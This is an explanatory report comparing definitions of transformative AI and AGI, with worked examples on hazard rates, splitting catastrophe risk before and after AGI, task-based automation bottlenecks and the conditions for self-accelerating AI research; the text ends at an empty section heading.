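# Transformative AI before AGI: the concept, and whether an economic transformation would raise the risk of catastrophe

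## The terms and the question

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly the whole range of cognitive tasks. One might arrive well before the other. AI that does only some kinds of work might profoundly change an economy before any system is general, if it does that work cheaply and in enough places. A general system might also leave daily life much the same for years because cost, law or caution limits its use.

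Whether an economic transformation comes before AGI matters for the risk of catastrophe, because the upheaval would change the society in which AGI arrives. That society may be richer and better prepared, or more divided and dependent on machines that few people understand.

### Capability and effect

AGI is a term for what a system can do, and transformative AI is a term for what happens to the world. Studying a system could therefore show that it is AGI, even if it is never used, but not that it is transformative. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety research, makes the same distinction, using AGI to refer to specific capabilities and transformative AI to refer to effects on human well-being through the economy, state power or international security.

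AGI could therefore exist in a single company's data centre with no customers, and a transformation could come from systems with large gaps in their abilities. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which set out the idea of transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives as one example AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might still be very bad at many other tasks.

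Forecasts of "AI by such a year" often conflate when a capability first exists, when firms build it into widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on things such as productivity, jobs or national security. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, separates the three. On its account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gaps can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole showed the productivity gains, though Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads much faster than wiring.

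### General-purpose technology and productivity

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, emphasize the link to further invention, in which progress in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. The electric motor replaced the steam engine in existing factories and also gave manufacturers a reason to design machines that steam could not have driven. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the same link can hold a technology back. If its makers and users deal with each other only at arm's length, each side innovates too little and too late, because it depends on advances by the other that it cannot foresee.

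A technology can be transformative without being general-purpose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of nuclear weapons, which permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers but had very little effect on the rest of the economy. The example is a useful check on any argument that infers danger directly from economic importance, or safety from economic unimportance.

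In this report, an economic transformation is a large and lasting rise in the growth of output or productivity caused by AI, whether or not AGI exists. Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) are easy to confuse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains them with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity (output per hour of work) is five times as high. TFP also counts the excavator, which costs as much as eight more employees. Alice and Bob therefore use equal inputs to dig the same length of trench, and their TFP is the same. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but he digs a mile and a half. His TFP is 50% higher than theirs, perhaps because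 he schedules the work better or has more skilled operators.

For a whole economy, TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 4%, capital by 6% and labour by 1.5%. If capital has a weight of one third and labour a weight of two thirds, capital contributes 2 points and labour contributes 1. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth, so most of the growth came from more equipment and more hours. A country that builds data centres quickly can therefore grow fast before anyone has learned to get more out of the same inputs. A rise in TFP also does not prove that AI caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among the other sources of TFP growth.

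Labour productivity in American business outside farming has risen by about 2.1% a year since 1947, a pace at which it doubles roughly every 33 years. Definitions differ on how far above that pace growth would have to rise to count as a "transformation".

### Catastrophe, hazard and cumulative risk

Catastrophe means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, including a permanent loss of human control. This is close to what philosophers call existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. His classes include extinction, a civilisation that never recovers from collapse, and one that reaches full technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. A permanent loss of control to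 AI would most naturally belong in the last class, because it could happen without anyone dying.

The bar for a catastrophe is very high here. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. He also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only killing everyone also removes everything that might have come later. He believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. The distinction can be useful even to someone who doubts his weighing. People can recover from a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month, or a depression that ruins a generation, so these disasters do not count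 as catastrophes in this report.

Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event from past cases alone, so probability here means the degree of belief that the available evidence warrants. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may house a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty.

Risk also builds up over time, at a rate called the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Life insurers use the same idea when they use the death rate at eighty among people who have reached eighty. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of getting through the period without a catastrophe is e<sup>−H</sup>, where e is about 2.718.

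A hypothetical hazard of 0.1% a year for twenty years adds up to 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The probability of survival is e<sup>−0.02</sup>, or about 98%, so the probability of catastrophe is just under 2%. Simply adding up the yearly hazards gives nearly the same answer when the total is small, but far too high an answer when it is large. A hazard of 10% a year over the same twenty years adds up to 2, or 200%, while the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−2</sup>, about 86%. Addition overshoots because the hazard in later years applies only if a catastrophe hasn't already happened.

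*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, notes that a hazard rate differs from a probability. The rate multiplied by the length of an interval gives roughly the chance of catastrophe only when the interval is short. The rate can also vary. In the reference scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how to divide computing power between safety and other research, cumulative hazard is 1.39, which means a 75% probability of catastrophe, and three quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of capability development. The 75% is a feature of the scenario, not a measurement. Some hazard accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology (state risk), and some comes from the step to a new level (transition risk). This distinction bears on whether going faster is more dangerous.

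### Splitting the total

With these terms the question can take an exact form. Let p1 be the risk before AGI: the probability of catastrophe during the period in which AI is changing the economy but AGI does not yet exist. Let p2 be the risk at AGI: the probability of catastrophe when AGI arrives or afterwards, given that none has happened before. Then

total risk = p1 + (1 − p1) × p2

The factor (1 − p1) is included because only a world that survives the earlier period can suffer a catastrophe in the later one. The question is whether an economic transformation before AGI makes this total larger or smaller than if AGI arrived in a largely unchanged economy.

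The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the formula. If p1 is 2% and p2 is 10%, then out of 1,000 possible histories without an early transformation, 20 end in catastrophe before AGI. Of the remaining 980, 10%, or 98, end in catastrophe at AGI or later. The total is 118 in 1,000, or 11.8%.

Suppose that a transformation raises p1 to 5%, perhaps because powerful tools spread faster than defences against them, but also lowers p2 to 6% by paying for safety research and giving governments years of practice with AI. Of 1,000 histories, 50 end in catastrophe before AGI, and 57 of the remaining 950 end in catastrophe later. The total risk is 10.7%, lower than before, although the period before AGI has become more than twice as dangerous. If the transformation instead leaves governments weaker and companies more reckless, and p2 rises to 12%, the total is 16.4%.

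| Invented case | p1 | p2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early transformation | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| Transformation, better preparation | 5% | 6% | 10.7% |
| Transformation, break-even | 5% | 7.2% | 11.8% |
| Transformation, worse preparation | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |

A more dangerous transition, then, need not mean more danger overall. On these figures, a fall of about 2.8 points in the risk at AGI would offset 3 extra points of risk before AGI. The calculation does not show whether overall risk is more likely to rise or fall. It is therefore not enough to argue that the transition will be turbulent, or that we will be better prepared. Anyone making either argument also needs to specify which of the two risks would change, in which direction, and whether the other would stay the same.

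Often it will not. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that greater wealth makes a planner more willing to pay for safety, and this spending could lower p1, p2 or both. Smaller disasters also link the terms. The cyberattack on the hospitals does not itself add to p1, since the world recovers. But it may lower p2 by frightening governments into useful preparation, or raise p2 by leaving them poorer and more suspicious of one another.

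The value of p2 also depends on the chance that AGI arrives at all. If that chance is 80%, and catastrophe follows in 12.5% of the histories in which AGI arrives, then p2 is 10%. If an economic boom increases funding for AI research and raises the chance of arrival to 96%, p2 rises to 12%, though AGI itself is no more dangerous than before. Histories in which AGI never arrives add nothing to p2, and any AI catastrophe in them counts toward p1. A comparison of totals therefore needs a common end date, such as 2100. Otherwise, a transformation that only makes AGI arrive sooner can look more dangerous than it is, because it brings forward a risk that the world would have faced anyway.

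The split also depends on the date of AGI, which may not be well defined. Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey is now old, and full automation requires deployment as well as ability, but the 69-year gap between two such similar-sounding milestones shows how much the date can depend on the definition.

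Changing the definition of AGI shifts risk between p1 and p2 without changing the total risk of catastrophe. In the case with better preparation, 107 histories in a thousand end in catastrophe, 50 before AGI and 57 at AGI or later. Someone with a looser definition, who dates AGI a few years earlier, might count 30 before and 77 at AGI or later. That person would report a p1 of 3% and a p2 of 7.9%, while agreeing with the first forecaster about every event in every history. Two estimates of p1 are comparable only if they use the same definition of AGI.

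If abilities stay very uneven, there may be no good place to draw the line. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion may come before AGI under any definition. If a system could outclass every human hacker but still couldn't run a small office, p1 would include a danger that people usually associate with AGI. In such cases, it is better to base an argument about risk on the capability that would do the damage and when it would arrive.

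## How transformative AI is defined, and where it parts from AGI

Karnofsky's 2016 post gives two definitions of transformative AI. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky adds a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it passes at least one of three tests:

- Science: the AI could do everything that human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
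- Jobs: the AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of the world's wages.
- Direct effect: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

The science test and the jobs test depend mainly on what the AI can do. A system that could do half of the world's paid work for what it costs to employ people would pass the jobs test even if nobody used it, but it would fail the rough definition because it would not have brought about any change. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thinks a system that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. This assumes that people would use such a system once they had it.

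The year in the jobs test also matters. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that the share of human tasks a machine can do depends on when it is measured, because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. They think machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. The investor Vinod Khosla's benchmark, AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, has this problem unless the list of tasks is tied to a particular year, as Karnofsky's is to 2016.

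Karnofsky wanted a looser term than AGI or superintelligence so as to include AI that outperforms people in only a few domains. One of his examples is a large fall in the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, though he adds that whether it counted would depend on how things played out. He included such cases because their risks and benefits could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention, and because they affected his forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, not all of which require copying most of what a human brain does. A forecast of transformative AI in his sense should therefore usually give an earlier date than the same person's forecast of AGI.

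The definition of transformative AI is loose about which abilities an AI must have but very strict about how large its effects must be. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, perhaps because of all the talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the scale Open Philanthropy had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

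### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the existing definitions were too vague to be much use in planning. In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but he did not say what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz's definition, also from 2018, covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and did not mention the AI's effects.

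Their own account starts from practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if, by the time it has happened, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity is an obvious example. Any attempt to get rid of it now would probably kill a great many people by disrupting health care and trade. But a change can be hard to undo without being very important. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s and remains the standard layout, although better ones may exist. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also ask how broad a change is, meaning how many parts of life it reaches, and how extreme it is for its time. They end up with three levels:

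- *Narrowly transformative AI* could change a single domain irreversibly, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, and a general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- *Radically transformative AI* could do the same and also sharply shift the measures of human progress, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

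The middle level is unfortunately named "transformative AI", which is Karnofsky's term for something with a much higher bar, corresponding to the radical level. Someone who reads that experts expect transformative AI within a decade needs to know whether they mean a change comparable to electricity or to the industrial revolution. Even at the radical level, the change could be good or bad. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone show the scale of the industrial revolution by plotting world output and war-making capacity, both of which turn sharply upward.

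No single invention is a precedent for the radical level. Economic historians do not agree that the steam engine alone would qualify, and past revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI could be different because it is a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that many separate AI services might together do most of the work in an economy without any one of them being generally intelligent. This is probably the clearest way for a transformation to come before AGI, though a sceptic could reply that a collection of services able to do everything is AGI. That reply holds only if AGI does not have to be one system.

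It's also uncertain whether the levels come in order. The domestication of plants and the steam engine each started a transformation that grew much larger, whereas nuclear weapons changed warfare but did not lead directly to anything broader. AI might reach the radical level without passing through the lower ones. Governments would then have no smaller transformation to learn from, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that preparation would be quite different.

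### Thresholds in growth rates

Economists have tried to replace the historical comparison with a number. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) count AI as transformative if it increases total factor productivity growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". If the average is 1% a year, this most naturally means growth of at least 3% to 5% a year. AI might achieve this by introducing new products and production methods, making mental labour abundant, or enabling new kinds of organisation.

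The forecasting literature uses a higher threshold. Sarma and colleagues report that people often quantify Karnofsky's definition as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and they credit models by Ajeya Cotra (2020) and Tom Davidson (2021), both written for Open Philanthropy, with developing the idea. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists a version of this threshold, also from Open Philanthropy, in which real output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the average since industrialisation. At 30% growth, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

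The two thresholds differ in what they measure and in how high they are. Growth from adding equipment alone would count toward the 30% threshold but not toward the TFP threshold of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal.

Some economists have also added speed to the definition. The 2024 draft credits Karnofsky with defining a transition that happens much faster than the earlier revolutions did, but Karnofsky's own definition doesn't limit how long the transition may take. The same three economists helped to organise a public statement, reported by Forbes (2026), that warns of a possible transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Including speed in the definition affects any argument about risk, because a society has far more time to adapt to a change that takes a century than to one that takes a decade.

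### When AGI comes first

In the definitions so far, transformative AI requires less ability than AGI, but much of the recent economics literature treats it as the harder milestone to reach. The working paper *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* is about systems that can automate essentially all work. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a study of existential risk and growth, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define transformative AI as a set of algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help, and that would completely automate human labour if deployed. They say this definition "largely coincides" with AGI but sets a "somewhat higher" bar, because transformative AI must also be widely applicable in the economy.

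Growiec and Prettner's definition excludes any AI that is worse than people at even one valuable task. Karnofsky wrote his to include AI that lacks many human abilities, yet Growiec and Prettner quote his phrase about the agricultural and industrial revolutions as if it described the same kind of AI.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have defined transformative AI both by its abilities and by its economic effects. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they recall telling the contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a technology like the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and to work out its effects. Amodei's phrase refers to millions of systems that match or beat the world's best minds in virtually every cognitive domain, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Under the threshold in the research agenda,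 also from 2025, a much less capable technology would be transformative if it raised productivity enough.

Under the full-automation definition, transformative AI cannot arrive before AGI, but the economy can still change a great deal before either exists. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a transition period in which AI fully automates some essential tasks while others still need people, and places that period before transformative AI. Someone following Karnofsky might call the same years the transformation itself, which would be a difference in terminology rather than a disagreement about what will happen.

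The full-automation definition can also conflict with the TFP threshold when growth is very fast. Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do all essential work, output growth could rise toward 20% to 30% a year, mainly because the economy keeps adding computers and robots. Suppose output and capital both grow by 25% a year, and capital earns practically all income. Capital then has a weight of 1 in the TFP calculation, so it accounts for all 25 points of output growth and TFP growth is zero. What may be the largest economic change described in this literature would therefore fail a test based on TFP, unless statisticians counted improvements in the machines separately from increases in their number.

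If AGI is a lower bar than transformative AI, it could already exist. In a September 2026 paper, Growiec and colleagues write that current language and reasoning models can be classified as AGI, and cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig (2023) and Keming Chen and colleagues (2026) in support. They find the economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and attribute this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise.

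Their claim depends heavily on defining AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across "a wide range of cognitive tasks". That is a much weaker standard than matching people across nearly the whole range. A model that writes, translates, codes and solves mathematical problems clearly covers a wide range, but it may still be unable to learn a new job over several months. Sarma and colleagues describe one attempt to measure the gap, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025. It splits human cognition into ten domains, adapts standard psychological tests to AI, and uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. Models have improved since then, so these scores don't establish whether a model from late 2026 would pass. But they show that systems with very broad uses can fall well short of a stricter definition.

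Companies have their own reasons to say that AGI has or hasn't arrived. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, pointing out that Claude can code about as well as Anthropic's best engineers. Elon Musk has claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors already count as AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan are unconvinced by such arguments, because matching people in one domain is evidence only of specialised competence. Search engines have recalled facts better than any person for at least a decade, and nobody calls them AGI.

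AGI has also been defined by profit. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to OpenAI's systems earning $100 billion in profits. If OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could gain less from OpenAI's later work, so the companies had a financial interest in when that happened. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness even if the technology stays the same. The threshold also defines AGI by its effect, and being defined by effect is usually what distinguishes transformative AI from AGI.

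The loosest claims that AGI has arrived seem reasonable under their own definitions, but they make AGI much less useful as a marker of danger. If AGI arrived in 2023, any future economic transformation comes after it, and the risk before AGI is zero.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI." In Fletcher and Vu Khan's account, an AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing it is a machine. AI becomes transformative when it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This resembles Karnofsky's half-of-wages test, but it relies on an employer's willingness to hire instead of directly comparing ability and cost.

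### One case under each definition

A hypothetical case shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose AI raises TFP growth from 1% to 4% a year for thirty years. Output per unit of input then grows to about 3.2 times its starting level (1.04<sup>30</sup>), instead of 1.35 times (1.01<sup>30</sup>). The AI writes software, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and designs products, but it can't do physical work or run a firm.

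| Definition | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | A matter of judgement |
| Karnofsky, science test | Probably not, if the research needs laboratory work |
| Karnofsky, jobs test | Possibly, through wages |
| Karnofsky, direct-effect test | Only if the rough definition is met |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Yes, if nobody could practically reverse it |
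| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | A matter of judgement |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 3 to 5 times average TFP growth | Yes at 3 times, no at 5 |
| Tenfold growth, or 30% a year | No |
| Growiec and Prettner, every valuable task | No |
| Mann, half of money-weighted jobs | Possibly |
| AGI as nearly all cognitive tasks | No, because it can't run a firm |
| AGI as most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Possibly |

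Whether AI confined to desk work would pass the jobs test is a close call, because AI can pass by covering either most full-time jobs or half of world wages. So many of the world's workers farm, build, drive or clean that such AI would probably not cover most full-time jobs. But desk work pays better on average, so it might cover half of wages. Mann's test is a close call for the same reason.

Output growth would still be far below the 30% threshold. Suppose the labour force stays the same size, capital grows as fast as output, and capital has a weight of one third. Output growth then equals TFP growth divided by two thirds, so if TFP growth rises from 1% to 4% a year, output growth rises from 1.5% to 6%. After thirty years the economy is 5.7 times its original size instead of 1.6 times. Most people would find that astonishing to live through, even though growth is only four times as fast.

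Whether the case compares with the industrial revolution depends largely on TFP growth from year 31 onward. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress that the industrial revolution began a period of growth that continues today, and they quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who calls it a "phase transition". If TFP growth stays at 4% once firms have automated their offices, the economy has entered a new regime, but if it falls back to 1%, the episode looks more like a very large version of electrification.

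Someone who uses the lower TFP threshold and a strict definition of AGI would therefore call this case a transformation before AGI, while Growiec and Prettner would see three decades in which transformative AI has not yet arrived. A risk estimate for "the arrival of transformative AI" could concern a world that meets either definition, and the dangers in those two worlds would be very different.

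### Is it a mistake to define AI by its effects?

One objection is that a definition by effect can only be applied afterwards. In the invented case, output per unit of input would be 3% above the old path after one year and about 16% above it after five. Economists would notice the gap, but they would not know whether the growth would last or how much of it was due to AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do, which is why their levels refer to the "potential" for change. In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose tracking many indicators together, from energy use to share prices and interest rates, and say that none need mark a sharp boundary. Financial markets could give the earliest signal, since prices reflect what investors expect, but investors may be wrong.

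This objection is serious for regulation. A law that took effect only once growth had tripled would come far too late to govern the systems that caused the growth. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it, while policies on jobs and education can wait until economic effects appear. The objection matters much less when the term is used in an argument about risk, because we can suppose that AI transforms the economy and ask what would follow, even if we couldn't recognise the transformation in its first year.

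Potential effects are easy to confuse with actual ones. Muehlhauser notes that when Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI a fair chance of arriving by 2036, it meant that the impact might be more or less locked in by then, not necessarily that it would be complete. In the invented case, transformative AI could be dated to the year the software's spread became unstoppable or to the end of the thirty years. A claim about potential also needs stated conditions, because nearly any useful technology could transform society if it were free and everyone adopted it. The claim should at least specify a cost, as Karnofsky's jobs test does.

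A deeper objection is that AI's effect depends on policy as well as on the technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, argues that outcomes depend more on the institutions that govern the technology's use than on what it can do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar point about surveillance. A government with enough money can already watch its whole population, and whether this permanently weakens dissent depends more on politics than on further technical progress.

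Two neighbouring countries might use the same AI model differently. One lets it prepare tax returns and contracts without supervision, and its TFP growth reaches 4%. The other requires a qualified person to check every document, and its growth reaches 1.5%. By the TFP threshold, the model is transformative in the first country but not in the second, so "transformative" makes sense only as a description of what a model does in a particular society.

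Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal regard this as an advantage, because a focus on outcomes draws attention to the policies that shape them. It is partly an advantage for assessing risk too, since a technology's danger also depends on the society that uses it. But it limits what anyone can infer from economic statistics. We can't conclude from slow growth in the cautious country that its AI is weak, or from fast growth next door that AGI is near. The rule about checking documents holds back productivity without reducing the model's ability to find flaws in a power company's software.

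## How partial automation could transform an economy

The AI in the last example could write software and keep accounts, but it couldn't do physical work or run a firm. How much such a system raises output depends on both the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't. Economists study this with a task model, which treats production as a combination of many tasks. A hospital, for example, needs diagnosis, nursing, cleaning and billing, and AI might make one or two of these very cheap without changing the others.

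The effect on output then depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so a hospital short of nurses gains nothing from faster billing. If σ is well above 1, the hospital can largely replace an expensive task with a cheap one. Between 0 and 1, faster billing helps a little, perhaps by freeing nurses from some paperwork, but the nurse shortage still limits how many patients the hospital can treat.

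### An example with ten tasks

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task, and σ is 0.5. That value is only an illustration, but it makes the arithmetic easy because output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of the ten tasks, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. If the amount of every task starts at 1, output also starts at 1.

AI then makes five of the tasks almost free, so the economy can do practically unlimited amounts of them. Dividing 1 by a very large amount gives almost 0, so the ten results now average 0.5, and output only doubles, to 2.

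This assumes that the 50 workers who used to do the automated tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the other five tasks, each of those has 20 workers and its amount doubles to 2. The average falls to 0.25 and output rises to 4, so moving the workers contributes as much to the quadrupling as the automation does. If only half of them move, output is 3.

More generally, if σ is below 1 and AI makes a share f of the tasks almost free, output is multiplied by (1 − f)<sup>1/(σ − 1)</sup> when all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If nobody moves, the exponent is σ/(σ − 1). The table uses σ = 0.5.

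| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Yearly growth if workers move and the change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 25.9% |

These growth rates come on top of growth from other sources, and they are very sensitive to σ. If workers move to the tasks that remain, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2.5 when σ is 0.25 and by 16 when σ is 0.75. At a σ of 1 or more, making the automated tasks almost free would raise output without limit. Two economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore expect very different growth if they assume different values of σ.

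Some of the example's assumptions make AI's economic effect look larger than it would be. It ignores the cost of the machines and treats workers as interchangeable, although a translator can't quickly retrain as a nurse.

### Bottleneck tasks

The quadrupling is a one-time rise in output. Once the workers have moved, growth falls back to its old rate. Making the AI a thousand times better at the same five tasks adds almost nothing, because the economy already has as much of their output as it can use. The other five are bottleneck tasks, which limit total output however cheap the rest become.

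For growth to continue at 7%, AI would have to keep taking over bottleneck tasks. With σ at 0.5, people would do 50% of the tasks after twenty years, 25% after forty and 12.5% after sixty. Every twenty years, AI would have to learn half of the remaining tasks, which would probably be harder than the ones it had already learned.

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang give a similar example in their 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They imagine an economy with two sectors, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, they suggest, the economy may only double in size. Using the harmonic mean, the economy grows by almost the same factor, 1.98, if the two sectors start out equal and the writers keep writing. The factor rises to 3.3 if the writers can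 retrain as builders.

By lowering prices, automation also shifts spending toward whatever AI can't yet do. As writing gets cheaper, for example, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on buildings. Ramani and Wang trace this idea to the economist William Baumol in the 1960s. It helps explain why televisions and food have become cheap relative to health care and education, which now take up more of people's incomes.

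In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these limits weak links. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

### Automating research

Automating research might raise growth for much longer than automating other work. A better building method, for example, makes builders more productive, which eases a bottleneck even if machines can't do the building. AI that was very good at research but poor at most other jobs could therefore affect the whole economy, which is why Karnofsky's definition includes a science test.

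Research has bottleneck tasks too. Ramani and Wang imagine a science with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summaries instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before the next paper can be finished. They quote the innovation researcher Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project where nobody may leave until every student has finished. Clancy concludes that unless we can automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all." That seems right if acceleration means a pace of discovery that keeps rising indefinitely. But in the task model, automating some of the steps still speeds up research once, and that might be worth a lot even if the pace never rises again.

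Discoveries also tend to get harder to make. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research could be an exception because its product can do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, so this kind of loop is not new, and its effect depends on how strong it is.

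Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and chips stays the same. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1% rise in efficiency makes each year's improvement more than 1% larger. If it makes the improvement exactly 1% larger, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if less, growth slows.

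Efficiency affects the next improvement in two ways. Existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones, and more capable models help with the research. The condition is

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on improvements) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 1%, and a 1% rise in capabilities makes improvements 0.5% larger. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the last figure rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small change in AI's usefulness could turn a slowing process into an accelerating one.

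Cunningham and colleagues also show that even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow if good ideas became scarce fast enough. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

### How strong the loop is now

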